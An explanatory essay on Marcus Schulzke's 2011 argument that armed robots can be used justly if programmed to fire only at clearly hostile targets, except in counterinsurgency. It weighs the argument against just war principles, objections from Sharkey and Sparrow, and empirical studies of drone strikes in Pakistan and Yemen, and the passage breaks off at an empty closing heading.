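# Marcus Schulzke's "Robots as Weapons in Just Wars" (2011)

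## The article, its question and the rules of war it applies

Marcus Schulzke's *Robots as Weapons in Just Wars* (2011) is an article on whether armies can use armed robots without breaking the moral rules on how to fight. Schulzke, a political scientist, answered that they can, provided the robots are programmed to use force only against the most clearly hostile targets. The one exception was counterinsurgency, meaning campaigns against armed rebels who live among a population whose support both sides seek. Schulzke advised against using robots in these campaigns because they might alienate the population and escalate the fighting.

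Schulzke's answer allows for the mistakes that robots would make. Schulzke compared robots with human soldiers, whose judgement suffers in battle in many ways that a machine's does not. The account of the argument below is based on the article's abstract, opening page and list of references.

### The author and the occasion

Schulzke was in the political science department of the University at Albany when the article came out, and received a doctorate there in 2013. According to the *Author profile* on E-IR, a website for international relations scholarship, the dissertation examined how soldiers make ethical decisions during counterinsurgency operations, and Schulzke also held a research fellowship at the University of Leeds. Schulzke then became a lecturer at the University of York. The later book *The Morality of Drone Warfare and the Politics of Regulation* (2016) continues this line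 of work. In it, Schulzke defends military drones as morally justifiable and adds that they could improve compliance with just war principles if governments regulated them well.

*Philosophy & Technology* received the manuscript of "Robots as Weapons in Just Wars" on 28 December 2010 and published it online on 28 April 2011. The article then appeared in John Sullins's special issue *Robotics* (2011). Much of the issue was about war, including other articles on the morality of unmanned aircraft and the law of robot warfare, but it also included one on robots that care for people.

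Schulzke said he wrote the article because weapons were developing so quickly. The two world wars had led to weapons so powerful and indiscriminate that unjust killing became possible on a massive scale, and the modern legal and moral limits on war come mainly from that experience. Theorists had struggled with each new military technology since. Schulzke wanted them to work out the limits on robots before these weapons were widely used.

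Armies had deployed thousands of robotic systems by 2011, nearly all of them under remote control. Homan (2011), in a speech that the Dutch institute Clingendael published, described most military robots as unarmed machines with "no brains to speak of". They did jobs such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal while a human operator controlled them from a safe distance. Armed robots were becoming more common, especially in the air, but a machine that could make ethical decisions on its own was still only theoretical. The part of Schulzke's argument about programming therefore largely concerned weapons that armies had hardly begun to field. They have since begun to do so, and during 2025 drones with newly developed autonomous features came into daily combat use in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

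Schulzke's 2011 article mainly addresses whether anyone could program the laws of war into a machine, and whether doing so would make the battlefield more restrained. Philosophers and engineers had other open questions about robotic weapons at the time. They asked whether politicians would start wars more readily, or wage covert ones almost continuously, once they had fewer soldiers to lose. They also asked whether a human would really stay involved each time a robot used lethal force, and who is to blame when a robot kills a civilian. Robert Sparrow had built an argument against killer robots on the question of blame, and Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, call it the most important argument against them.

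The counterinsurgency exception was large at the time, because the United States and its allies were fighting insurgents in Afghanistan. Homan spoke of an army that no longer sought battle to destroy the enemy and hoped instead to win over the population. An army that took Schulzke's advice would have kept its armed robots out of much of its fighting.

### Discrimination and proportionality

Just war theory is the tradition of moral thought about when people may go to war and how they may fight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* places it between realism, the view that morality stops applying once war begins, and pacifism, the view that nothing could justify war. Just war theorists hold that some wars can be justified, but that morality limits how even those may be fought.

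Just war theorists usually divide the subject in two. *Jus ad bellum* concerns the resort to war, including whether there is a just cause, whether any less harmful option remains, and whether the war has a reasonable chance of success. *Jus in bello* concerns particular acts within the war. Schulzke's article is about two rules of *jus in bello*.

Discrimination, which lawyers call distinction, requires those who fight to tell military objectives from civilians and attack only the former. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the people they may target are combatants, fighters, and civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. A uniform therefore does not always show whether someone is a lawful target. A farmer who joins an ambush becomes one by taking part, and an attacker has to recognise this from the farmer's conduct.

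The principle of discrimination forbids attacks aimed at civilians, but not every attack in which civilians die. Under proportionality, the civilian harm that an attacker foresees but does not intend must not be excessive relative to the expected military advantage.

The Old Bridge at Mostar, in Bosnia and Herzegovina, shows why there have to be two rules, because both troops and civilians used it in 1993. The Bosnian army held positions nearby and moved soldiers, food and materiel across the bridge, and residents on both banks of the river Neretva relied on it too. On 8 November a tank of the Croatian Defence Council, the Bosnian Croats' armed force, fired on the bridge all day, and by evening it was about to collapse. A United Nations tribunal later tried six of the Bosnian Croat leaders. Laura Tribess's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Prlić et al.*, a case study for teaching the laws of war,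 reprints what the judges wrote about the bridge.

In 2013 the trial judges found that the bridge had been a military target because the Bosnian army needed it to supply its front line, even though civilians also used it. But its destruction almost completely isolated the Muslim enclave on the right bank, and people there could not get food or medical supplies. A majority held that this harm was out of proportion to the military advantage, so on their reasoning the tank crew had been wrong to destroy the bridge even though it was a legitimate target.

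The judges did not all agree. Jean-Claude Antonetti, who presided over the trial, could not see how proportionality applied at all, because he thought that if the bridge was a military objective, it simply had to be destroyed. In 2017 the appeals judges, with one dissent, reversed the finding that destroying the bridge was a crime. The charge was wanton destruction of property without military necessity, and they reasoned that because the bridge was a military target, destroying it could not in itself meet that definition. They did not find that the harm to civilians had been proportionate. The dissenting judge, Fausto Pocar, objected that a disproportionate attack is unlawful whatever its target, so military necessity cannot justify it.

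The ICRC's 2023 factsheet *The Principle of Proportionality*, written for cyber operations, explains the treaty wording. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The advantage has to be military, so breaking the population's morale does not count. Benefits that are speculative or would appear only in the long run do not count either. The attacker must weigh this advantage against both direct and foreseeable indirect harm to civilians, such as hunger on the far bank after a bridge is destroyed.

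The test also depends on what a reasonable commander, acting in good faith on the information available, could have foreseen at the time. An attack may therefore have been proportionate even if it killed more civilians than anyone had reason to expect, while a reckless attack that happened to kill nobody may still have been disproportionate. Philosophers often express this in terms of expected harm, which is the average of the possible harms, each weighted by its probability. If an attack has a one-in-ten chance of killing twenty civilians and otherwise kills none, its expected harm is two deaths. A computer seems well suited to this calculation, but it is only the first step in judging proportionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people think the morality of killing depends only on comparing total harms. Most would, for instance, weigh harms the attacker intended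 differently from those the attacker merely foresaw. The rule also doesn't specify how many civilian deaths the destruction of a supply route would justify.

Schulzke's abstract names only two *jus in bello* rules, discrimination and proportionality. The usual list also includes necessity, which requires the least harmful means feasible. This rule clearly applies to robots too. If an army could stop an enemy by sending a machine close enough to disable a vehicle, destroying the vehicle with its crew inside might be proportionate and still be wrong.

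### Conduct in war, whoever started it

The article covers only *jus in bello*, so its conclusion does not address the decision to go to war. A robot could obey both rules throughout a war that its government should never have begun. The worry that robots make it easier for politicians to start wars, already familiar in 2011, also falls outside Schulzke's question. In *Robots of just war*, the legal article in the same special issue, Pagallo (2011) asked how military robots affect both the resort to war and conduct within it.

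Just war theorists disagree about whether conduct can be judged separately like this. On the traditional view, which Michael Walzer defended in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), all combatants may attack one another whatever they are fighting for, so it makes sense to ask whether a weapon complies with the rules without first asking whose cause is just. Revisionists such as Jeff McMahan reject this equality between the two sides. They argue that combatants with a wrongful aim act wrongly unless they put down their arms.

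Schulzke cites both Walzer and McMahan, and the dispute affects which armies the article's conclusion applies to. Traditionalists think a robot that fires only at enemy soldiers and never harms a civilian has fought properly, but revisionists think it has killed people wrongfully if it served the aggressor, and no improvement in its programming would change that. A revisionist could therefore accept Schulzke's conclusion only for armies that have a just cause. The dispute has less effect on the law, since most revisionists think the existing law of war can stay much as it is for practical reasons.

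### What counts as a robot

Schulzke observed that many advanced weapons are robotic in a loose sense, but the article uses the word more narrowly, to cover autonomous weapons, semiautonomous weapons and remotely controlled drones. This excludes the unarmed machines that made up most of the military robots in service. The weapons it includes still differ greatly in how the decision to fire is made, since a drone has a human pilot while some other machines choose their own targets.

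With a remotely controlled drone, a person decides whether to attack. Whether the attack meets the rule of discrimination depends on how much the camera shows, what the pilot knows about the people on the ground, and whether tiredness or pressure affects the pilot's judgment. The pilot or a commander also has to judge proportionality. In these respects, the drone raises much the same questions as a high-altitude bomber, except that it has nobody on board who can be killed.

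An autonomous weapon has no pilot to make the judgement. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose 2009 book Schulzke cites, uses "autonomy" to mean that a machine, once given a task, can pick out a target and attack it without further human intervention. In his sense, the word does not imply free will or moral agency, the capacity to understand moral reasons and answer for one's acts. For such a weapon, discrimination becomes partly an engineering problem, because people have to decide in advance which signs mark a target as hostile, and the sensors have to detect those signs in dust, at night or in a crowd. Semiautonomous weapons fall in between. For example, a machine may find and follow a target but leave a person to approve the shot, in which case much depends on whether that person has the time and information to refuse.

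The two rules apply to all of these weapons, so it makes some sense to treat them together. But Schulzke's condition that programmers make the robot fire only at the most clearly hostile targets is a safeguard only where the program has some control over the shot. For a piloted drone, the nearest equivalent is an order to the pilot, and armies have always been able to give soldiers orders of that kind.

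The grouping also affects what can count as evidence. Piloted drones were the robots with a combat record in 2011, and how carefully their crews carried out strikes is weak evidence of how well a machine would choose targets alone. Sharkey (2009), whom Schulzke also cites, held that no autonomous robot had the sensing abilities to tell combatants from innocent people. This objection applies only to autonomous weapons, for which Schulzke's condition matters most.

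## Schulzke's case for robots that hold their fire

Schulzke's abstract makes the case in three sentences. The numbered version below is a reconstruction that keeps the abstract's order:

1. Robots make mistakes in battle.
2. Soldiers make mistakes too, and they do so under many impairments that robots mostly lack.
3. Robots can therefore show at least as much restraint as soldiers.
4. Armies can therefore use robots justly, provided that programmers make them spare all but the most clearly hostile targets.

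The first three steps are factual. Someone could in principle test them by counting wrongful shootings by robots and by soldiers in similar conditions. The fourth step is moral, and it seems to need the premise, not stated in the abstract, that a weapon is acceptable if it does no worse than the soldiers who would otherwise fight. Robert Sparrow has criticised using human conduct as the standard in this way.

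The first step is easy to support. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), whose survey *Robots in War* Schulzke cites, describe a semi-autonomous cannon that malfunctioned in October 2007, killing nine of the South African army's own soldiers and wounding 14. They add that teams now write programs with millions of lines of code, so no one person knows the whole program or can predict with certainty what a command will do. Failures like these have nothing to do with fear or fatigue. A software fault can also affect every machine that runs the program, whereas an exhausted soldier's bad judgement usually affects only that soldier's decisions.

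The third step follows less securely from the second, because a machine that never gets tired or frightened may still be unable to tell a rifle from a shovel. The firing rule in the fourth step partly makes up for this, since a robot that recognises people poorly can still avoid killing civilians if it rarely fires.

In an invented example, 100 people are in a street and five of them are fighters. A robot with a loose rule might fire at 90% of the fighters and 10% of the civilians, or an average of 4.5 fighters and 9.5 civilians. If its programmers require much stronger signs of hostility, it might fire at only 40% of the fighters and one civilian in a thousand. It would then fire at an average of two fighters and about 0.1 civilians, which spares nearly all the civilians but lets three of the five fighters go.

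The rule is stricter than discrimination requires, since an enemy soldier asleep in barracks is a lawful target but isn't doing anything clearly hostile. The rule also doesn't ensure that an attack is proportionate. A gunman firing from a crowded market is clearly hostile, but a missile aimed at the gunman could still do excessive harm to the people nearby.

### What calling the robot a weapon changes

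If a robot is a weapon, as Schulzke's title has it, we can judge it as we judge a rifle, by whether it can hit a soldier without hitting a civilian and whether the people using it take care to do so. Both depend on how programmers set the robot's firing rule and where commanders send it. The robot doesn't have to be a moral agent, just as a rifle doesn't have to understand the difference between a soldier and a civilian.

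This makes the engineering task smaller. Lin and colleagues set aside whether anyone could build a perfectly ethical robot. They thought engineers only had to build one that broke the laws of war less often than soldiers do, which they called a low standard given how often soldiers break them. They also warned that programming a machine to comply might be harder than it first appears.

The comparison with a rifle has limits. In the abstract, Schulzke also credits robots with exercising restraint, which a rifle cannot do, and Schulzke's 2013 article describes autonomous weapons as agents in a military hierarchy.

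Governments can change how people use a weapon. In May 2013 President Barack Obama announced a stricter rule for American drone strikes outside declared war zones, requiring near certainty that a strike would cause no civilian casualties. According to *Double Standards* (2021), a study of the policy's effects in Pakistan, Obama was responding to growing criticism of civilian deaths. Schulzke's rule is similarly cautious but concerns the target rather than bystanders.

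Civilian casualties per strike in Pakistan fell from between 2.4 and 2.9 under George W. Bush to about 0.4 under Obama, according to a database that Saeed and Spagat tabulated in *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*. But most of Obama's strikes there took place before the 2013 rule, so the rule can explain little of the difference. Saeed and Spagat mention better technology as well as tighter procedures.

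### Evidence that war impairs soldiers' judgement

Schulzke's reference list includes soldiers' memoirs, histories of killing in war and research on sleep. The sleep research includes an experiment by Olsen, Pallesen and Eid, published in 2010, on how sleep loss affects military officers' moral reasoning. The participants were 71 first-year officer cadets in the Norwegian military, according to Sleep Education's *Sleep Deprivation Impairs Troops’ Moral Decision-making Ability* (2010).

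The researchers compared how cadets reasoned about moral dilemmas when rested and after five days of sleeping about two and a half hours a night. Their main measure, the P-score, is roughly the percentage of weight a person gives to general moral principles rather than existing rules or personal interests. The cadets averaged 35.35 when rested and scored lower when short of sleep. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work*, a later experiment, reports that scores fell more among the cadets who reasoned most from principle when rested. It found the same pattern among people working nights, but the drop was considerably smaller.

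The 2010 result supports Schulzke's second step but complicates the third. According to Sleep Education's summary, tired officers are more likely to go "by the book", as a programmed robot always does. If the harm of sleep loss is that officers stop thinking about the principles behind the rules, the robot has no advantage over them, because it never could think about those principles. It would have an advantage over officers who start to favour themselves, and the researchers found that self-serving judgements also increased.

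A follow-up published after Schulzke's article used conditions closer to combat. Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik (2013) put 62 naval cadets through two simulated missions, one rested and one after the same five days of short sleep. Half did the rested mission first. Just before each mission, the cadets had ten minutes to write down every tactical and moral problem that might come up. The researchers based their definition of a moral problem on just war principles, including discrimination and proportionality. A typical answer was that the crew might not get targeting data good enough to tell enemies from locals.

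Rested cadets listed 2.96 moral problems on average and tired cadets listed 2.02. Tired cadets also listed fewer tactical problems, 3.51 compared with 4.70. The problems they listed were not significantly less important on average, and the researchers suggested that training had made the obvious ones automatic. They didn't measure what the cadets did in the simulator, so the study shows that tired officers overlook moral problems but not that they kill more civilians.

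Other research is less clear. In an experiment by Killgore and colleagues, people who had been awake for 53 hours took longer to make moral decisions. *Battlefield ethics training*, an article on teaching ethics in field exercises, reports that their decisions were no worse. Olsen and colleagues report that in the same experiment, sleepless people more often judged difficult courses of action to be appropriate.

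The evidence on anger comes from a survey of American soldiers and Marines in Iraq, published in 2006 by the US Army Surgeon General's office. Arkin lists its findings in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians as those with low levels, and losing a team member was linked to more ethical violations. These are self-reports, which probably understate the problem. They also cover beatings and vandalism that a robot wouldn't commit, and are weaker evidence about mistaken shootings.

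Human psychology can also keep soldiers from firing. Arkin cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15% of 400 American soldiers interviewed in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the chance to. Historians have disputed Marshall's figures. But if many soldiers do hesitate to kill, a robot without emotions lacks that hesitation too, and its restraint has to come entirely from its program.

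### Arkin's similar argument

Arkin was making much the same case at the time. He didn't expect robots to behave perfectly in battle, but was convinced that they could behave more ethically than soldiers. Like Schulzke, he noted that machines need not feel anger or fear. He added that people under stress tend to fit new information into what they already believe, which may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also expected robots to have better sensors, to combine information faster than people can, and to report the misconduct of soldiers working alongside them.

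Schulzke's firing rule might be practical mainly because, as Arkin argued, a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier who sees someone holding an object may die by waiting to find out what it is. A robot can wait, because if it guesses wrong the army loses only a machine. Arkin concluded that a robot has no need to shoot first and ask questions later, and that a commander could sacrifice it when necessary.

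This works best when the robot is alone. If it is guarding a convoy or walking ahead of a patrol, soldiers can die if it delays firing, and commanders will want it to fire sooner. Being safe also does not guarantee restraint. Drone pilots are in no physical danger, yet Arkin himself cites news reports that blamed drone crews for Afghan civilian deaths, and he worries that killing from a great distance can numb the people who do it.

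Schulzke's condition is only a single cautious rule about when to fire, while Arkin wanted to build the laws of war into the machine. His laboratory was designing a system that would translate treaties and battlefield ethics into a form a computer could reason with in real time, using logics that can represent what is required, permitted and forbidden. Other parts of the system would keep the robot's behaviour within limits based on those rules and tighten those limits after a violation. People would also have to decide in advance who was responsible for the mission.

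Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary" and listed the remaining problems, including how to build software that could reliably tell combatants from noncombatants. Schulzke's simpler rule also needs such software, but it only has to recognise the obvious cases.

### The counterinsurgency exception

Schulzke warns that robots may alienate the population in a counterinsurgency. This concern is different from the worry about mistakes, because a robot could respect discrimination and proportionality with every shot and still turn people against the army that is fighting for their support.

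Schulzke's reference list includes David Kilcullen's *The Accidental Guerrilla* (2009), which describes one way this could happen. Kilcullen is a former Australian officer who advised the American general David Petraeus in Iraq. *The Hegemon Dilemma*, a review of the book, summarizes his cycle of four phases. In the first, infection, a group such as al-Qaeda establishes a base in a remote area, where the locals may not much like it. In the second, contagion, the group spreads its message by word and deed. In the third, intervention, an outside power enters the area to destroy the base. In the fourth, rejection, local people rise up against the outsiders, whatever they think of the group, and the extremists may end up stronger than before.

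The accidental guerrillas join the fight in the last phase. They fight because outsiders came, so accurate robots remove only part of their grievance. Killing fewer civilians would give them fewer reasons for revenge, but foreign machines patrolling their valley would still be an intervention.

Another reason for caution, which the abstract doesn't mention, is that the firing rule protects civilians less well when fighters are a small part of the population around them, as insurgents usually are. If the five fighters in the earlier example were among 1,000 people instead of 100, the strict robot would shoot at about one civilian for every two fighters. Sparrow's *Robots and respect* also concludes that using autonomous weapons against insurgents is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future, though it doesn't rule out more constrained uses.

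### Do drone strikes make insurgencies worse?

Most of the statistical evidence on backlash comes from Pakistan, where the United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes from 2004 onwards, nearly all of them in the Federally Administered Tribal Areas on the Afghan border. The effects of the strikes are hard to determine because the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) may have struck more often when it expected attacks. A simple comparison would then make the strikes seem to have caused the violence they were meant to prevent.

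Two studies found that violence fell. Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, compared weeks with and without strikes in each of the region's seven districts from 2007 to 2011. They argued that weather, the supply of drones and officials' schedules made the exact week of a strike close to random. The districts averaged 0.88 militant attacks a week, and 0.68 in weeks with a strike. Attacks didn't rise in neighbouring areas. But they found no basis for saying that the effect lasted beyond the week of the strike, and they had no data to test whether strikes helped militants recruit.

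Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, linked the drone programme as a whole to nine to thirteen fewer insurgent attacks a month in the affected area, which had seen about 21 a month the year before. The damage from the strikes couldn't account for all of the drop. Insurgents who feared being hit also moved around less, communicated less and stopped trusting one another.

Nationwide studies mostly found the opposite. In *Gone with the wind* (2023), Mahmood and Jetter used the fact that drones fly less well in strong wind. Wind shouldn't affect terrorism in any other way, so if attacks are rarer after windy days, the likely reason is that there were fewer strikes. They estimated that strikes caused up to 19% of all terror attacks in Pakistan between 2006 and 2016. Anti-American protests also increased. In their earlier working paper, *Military Intervention via Drone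 Strikes* (2019), they also found more Google searches for terms such as "jihad" and "Taliban video" after strikes, which they took as a sign of radicalisation among ordinary Pakistanis.

*Comment on "Gone with the Wind"* (Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues, 2023) reproduced all the wind method's results, and they held up in three of four further checks. In the fourth, which allowed for differences between years, the link between wind and strikes became much weaker. Without a solid link, researchers can't use wind to show what the strikes caused.

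Saeed and Spagat had reached a similar conclusion using other sources of variation (cloud, rain and the closure of a drone base). They found that each strike led to at least one suicide bombing somewhere in Pakistan within a month, usually within 400 kilometres. They estimated that 27% to 33% of the country's suicide bombings between July 2008 and the end of 2016 were reactions to drone strikes.

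Strikes can lead to more terrorist attacks without alienating the population and driving angry recruits to the group. Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, compared strikes that killed their target, a terrorist leader, with strikes that missed. The leader's group carried out more attacks after a hit than after a miss, and the increase was statistically significant in three of the following six months, when it ranged from 48% to 70%. Rigterink found that the pattern fitted a loss of control better than a public backlash. New leaders struggled to restrain their fighters, and attacks on civilians, which leaders tend to discourage, were among those that rose most.

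Surveys of local opinion also disagree. In a 2010 poll covering the tribal areas, 90% of respondents opposed American military operations there, though some may have been afraid to say otherwise. Aqil Shah later asked people from North Waziristan, the most heavily struck district, whether drone strikes created new militants. Saeed and Spagat report that 71% said no and 8% said yes, but they note that Shah's sample leaned towards elders, officials and others whom the Taliban targeted. Butt (2019), reviewing Shah's article *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?*, quotes its conclusion that strikes had no significant impact on recruitment.

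Some of these results can be true together. Drones may keep militants in hiding where they fly while provoking attacks in distant cities, which a study of the border region alone would miss. On balance, the evidence supports Schulzke's claim that robots *may* escalate an insurgency, but it is too divided to show that they usually do, or that alienation is the main reason when they do.

Strikes can also harm relations with civilians without killing any. In *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records*, Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues (2025) traced mobile phones near 74 American strikes in Yemen between 2010 and 2012. About 4,500 phone users, 5.3% of those nearby, left the area for at least a day, and roughly a quarter of them stayed away for more than a month. People fled even when no civilian casualties were reported, although the effects were larger when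 there were some. The study didn't measure hostility, but the movement it recorded suggests that better targeting wouldn't remove every grievance.

Piloted drones are also an imperfect stand-in for autonomous weapons because people chose the targets in Pakistan, often on looser grounds than Schulzke would allow. In what the CIA called signature strikes, crews attacked unidentified men because their behaviour looked like that of militants. A robot that fired only at the most clearly hostile people might cause less anger, or more if people find it worse to be killed by a machine's decision, and we can't tell which from the drone studies.

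Most of these studies also compare drone strikes with no strikes, while an army deciding whether to follow Schulzke's advice has to compare robots with the soldiers or aircraft it would otherwise send. A 2014 study of Afghanistan by Jason Lyall comes closer to that comparison. Johnston and Sarbahi report that Lyall found insurgents attacked more after air strikes in general, but that the increase after drone strikes alone was statistically insignificant in five of six models.

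## Objections: can a machine tell who may be attacked, and weigh the harm?

Schulzke's firing rule requires a machine that can recognise a clearly hostile person. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor at the University of Sheffield, doubts that armies can count on ever having one. Sharkey (2012) gave a full version of this objection in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, a year after Schulzke's article came out, so the replies made here on Schulzke's behalf are reconstructions, except for those other writers have made.

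### Recognising a civilian

The Israeli Harpy is a flying weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal, looks the signal up in a database, and dives onto the radar if it isn't friendly. Sharkey points out that the Harpy can't distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

Sharkey thinks robots lack three things they would need to get better at telling who may be attacked. The first is adequate sight. Cameras, lasers and heat sensors may show that something is a human being but little more, and British teenagers could defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. The second is a definition of a civilian that programmers could turn into code, since the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. The third is the common sense to work out what people on a battlefield are doing, which a machine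 would still lack even if it saw every uniform perfectly. Sharkey suspects that no computer could ever match soldiers at this.

Better cameras wouldn't help a robot identify lawful targets in some of the cases that Sparrow describes in *Robots and respect*. In many conflict zones men carry weapons as a matter of honour, so a rifle doesn't show that its owner is a fighter. A badly wounded soldier lying alone is not a lawful target, but he may look to a computer just like a soldier lying in ambush.

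Schulzke could reply that a strict firing rule needs only a short list of hostile acts, such as shooting at someone, and not a definition of a civilian. The robot would spare everybody else, including the man with the rifle, the wounded soldier, and the soldier in ambush until he opened fire.

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, derives nearly the same rule from the law. Where fighters wear no uniform, human soldiers can't tell who is who either, and the law requires them to treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian until they join the fighting. Wood suggests that a cautious program could follow the same rule by checking whether people are armed and whether they are aiming at friendly troops or civilians. Such a program would often miss lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by mobile phone or lay roadside bombs, although soldiers may lawfully attack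 all of them.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, offers a hard case for any program of this kind. A frightened mother runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that machines are good at telling toy guns from real ones. But Heller accepts that a soldier would understand the scene better than a robot if the guns looked real and the mother said nothing to reveal that they were toys.

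Heller then describes a more realistic soldier, a terrified new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a friend die. The children are now fifteen, and this soldier is very likely to shoot them. Schulzke's point about impaired judgement is strongest here, but the robot would shoot them too if its programmers had listed aiming a gun as a clearly hostile act. It would spare them only if it had to wait for an actual shot, and it can reasonably wait only when there are no soldiers beside it to protect.

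Machine vision has improved a lot since Sharkey wrote. Heller reports that one commercial security system recognises certain types of weapon with nearly 95% certainty, and that another program sorts photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, about as well as people do. Wood argues that in wars between uniformed armies, most of the task is recognising objects such as tanks and uniforms. Wood also notes claims that South Korean sentry guns can recognise several gestures of surrender. This weakens Sharkey's point about sight, at least in good conditions, but does much less to answer the point about common sense.

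### What a strict rule costs

A robot that is right 95% of the time could still hit many civilians in a crowd. Suppose 1,000 civilians and 40 fighters share a district. Under a loose rule, the robot hits 90% of the fighters and 5% of the civilians, while under a strict rule it hits 30% of the fighters and 0.1% of the civilians. The last row of the table shows the strict rule with only four fighters in the district.

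| Rule | Fighters present | Fighters hit | Fighters missed | Civilians hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 40 | 36 | 4 | 50 |
| Strict | 40 | 12 | 28 | 1 |
| Strict | 4 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1 |

The machine kills more civilians than fighters under the loose rule, but twelve fighters for each civilian under the strict rule. However, the strict rule leaves 28 fighters in place. They may go on to kill people, or the army may send soldiers or aircraft after them. If those forces kill one civilian for every four fighters, they will kill seven more civilians in dealing with the other 28. The strict rule would then lead to eight civilian deaths rather than one, which is still far fewer than the fifty under the loose rule.

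With only four fighters present, the same robot hits about 1.2 fighters for each civilian, even though its sensors and program haven't changed. To get back to twelve fighters per civilian, its makers would have to cut its error rate on civilians to one in 10,000. An error rate measured on a test range therefore can't show that a robot is discriminating enough unless its users also know how many fighters and civilians will be around it.

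Sparrow has doubts about using robots against insurgents and against infantry in cities, but accepts that they might identify military targets very reliably at sea, in the air or against armour within a set area. This is because there are few civilians near a submarine, and tanks differ from cars in shape, heat and radar signature.

Simpson and Müller are more hopeful about irregular enemies. When Islamic State held territory in Syria and Iraq, they noted that its fighters often used pick-up trucks with heavy machine guns mounted on the back, and suggested that robots could patrol those areas and attack only such trucks. This amounts to Schulzke's firing rule applied to vehicles instead of people. Simpson and Müller expected the fighters to respond with camouflage and human shields, so the robots would probably miss more of them over time.

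### Weighing the harm

Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose and aim a weapon so that it harms as few civilians as possible. The American military already had software for this, known as "bugsplat". If a school with 200 children were near the target, the software might find a bomb that killed only 50 of them. The hard problem is to decide whether to attack at all, given what the attack would achieve and whom it would kill. Sharkey thinks this requires human judgement that no program can compute, and wants accountable commanders to make the decision.

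Schulzke could agree and leave the decision to a commander. Before launch, the commander would judge how much civilian harm the mission could justify, then limit the robot to one area, a short period and a small weapon. The robot would only have to follow its firing rule.

The commander's judgement can go out of date. Families may return to a street, or the enemy unit may leave, so that the attack no longer gains anything. Armies already accept some delay between judgement and attack, since a cruise missile can take up to 15 minutes to arrive, as Heller notes, but the delay would be much longer for a robot on patrol all day. The robot could call its commander whenever the situation changed, but Sparrow objects that it would then lose much of its military value, and that a machine too crude to judge an ethical question can't be trusted to notice when one has come up. The reconstructed reply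 therefore works for short missions in places that change slowly.

Heller agrees that machines won't soon be able to judge military advantage, but doubts that soldiers do it well either. He also thinks precise weapons make the judgement easier. In his view, using a tiny drone to kill one military leader with a few grams of explosive would always be proportionate, because the expected harm to civilians would be zero. The expected harm is zero only if the drone never mistakes somebody else for the leader.

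Wood's main example challenges Schulzke from the other direction. An enemy command centre in a city usually has five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries, and Wood supposes that destroying it would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill all the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol.

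Wood argues that the drone doesn't break the rule of discrimination if the bomb doesn't, even though the drone singles out civilians and shoots them. Wood's reasons are that discrimination governs attacks rather than weapons, that the commander directs both weapons at the command centre, and that a bomb can't distinguish between people at all. On this view, an army could lawfully use robots much less careful than the ones Schulzke wanted. The drone would break Schulzke's firing rule, because a cleaner with a mop is not a clearly hostile target. But if the commander obeyed the rule by dropping the bomb instead, more civilians would die. Schulzke compared robots with soldiers, and a rule that makes sense in that comparison can lead to more deaths when the alternative is a bomb.

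### Is it enough to do better than soldiers?

Sparrow also rejects the comparison with soldiers on moral grounds. A soldier who carelessly kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters cannot defend himself by pointing out that other soldiers usually kill three. We expect soldiers never to kill civilians deliberately or negligently, even though armies seldom live up to this. Sparrow therefore argues in *Robots and respect* that an army may send a machine that will foreseeably break the rules only if the final number of civilian deaths is all that matters. Many just war theorists reject this consequentialist view, which judges acts by their outcomes alone.

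Simpson and Müller defend robots without relying on the total number of deaths. They start with an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1-in-500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everybody's risk, and 20 die. Another almost removes the risk for 19 million people but multiplies it by five for the remaining million. Only 11 die, but the policy is unfair to that million, who bear more risk so that others are safer.

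Robots would be unfair in the same way if they protected an army's soldiers by putting enemy civilians in greater danger. But if civilians face less risk from an army with robots than from an all-human army, both soldiers and civilians gain, even though the soldiers gain more. Simpson and Müller compare this to a dam above a village. The dam might burst, but the villagers have good reason to accept it if they were more likely to drown in the floods it prevents. Simpson and Müller add that the risk from robots must be as low as is technologically feasible, so an army can't stop improving its robots once they do better than the average soldier.

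This is the best answer to Sparrow that Schulzke could borrow, but it sets a higher standard than his abstract, which claims only that robots can show at least as much restraint as soldiers. A robot could also fail Simpson and Müller's test in a way that an overall count of civilian deaths would hide. It might be safer than soldiers for most people but more dangerous for farmers who carry long tools, which would put those farmers in the position of Lenman's unlucky million. Anyone applying the test would need error rates for different groups of civilians.

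### Respect for the enemy

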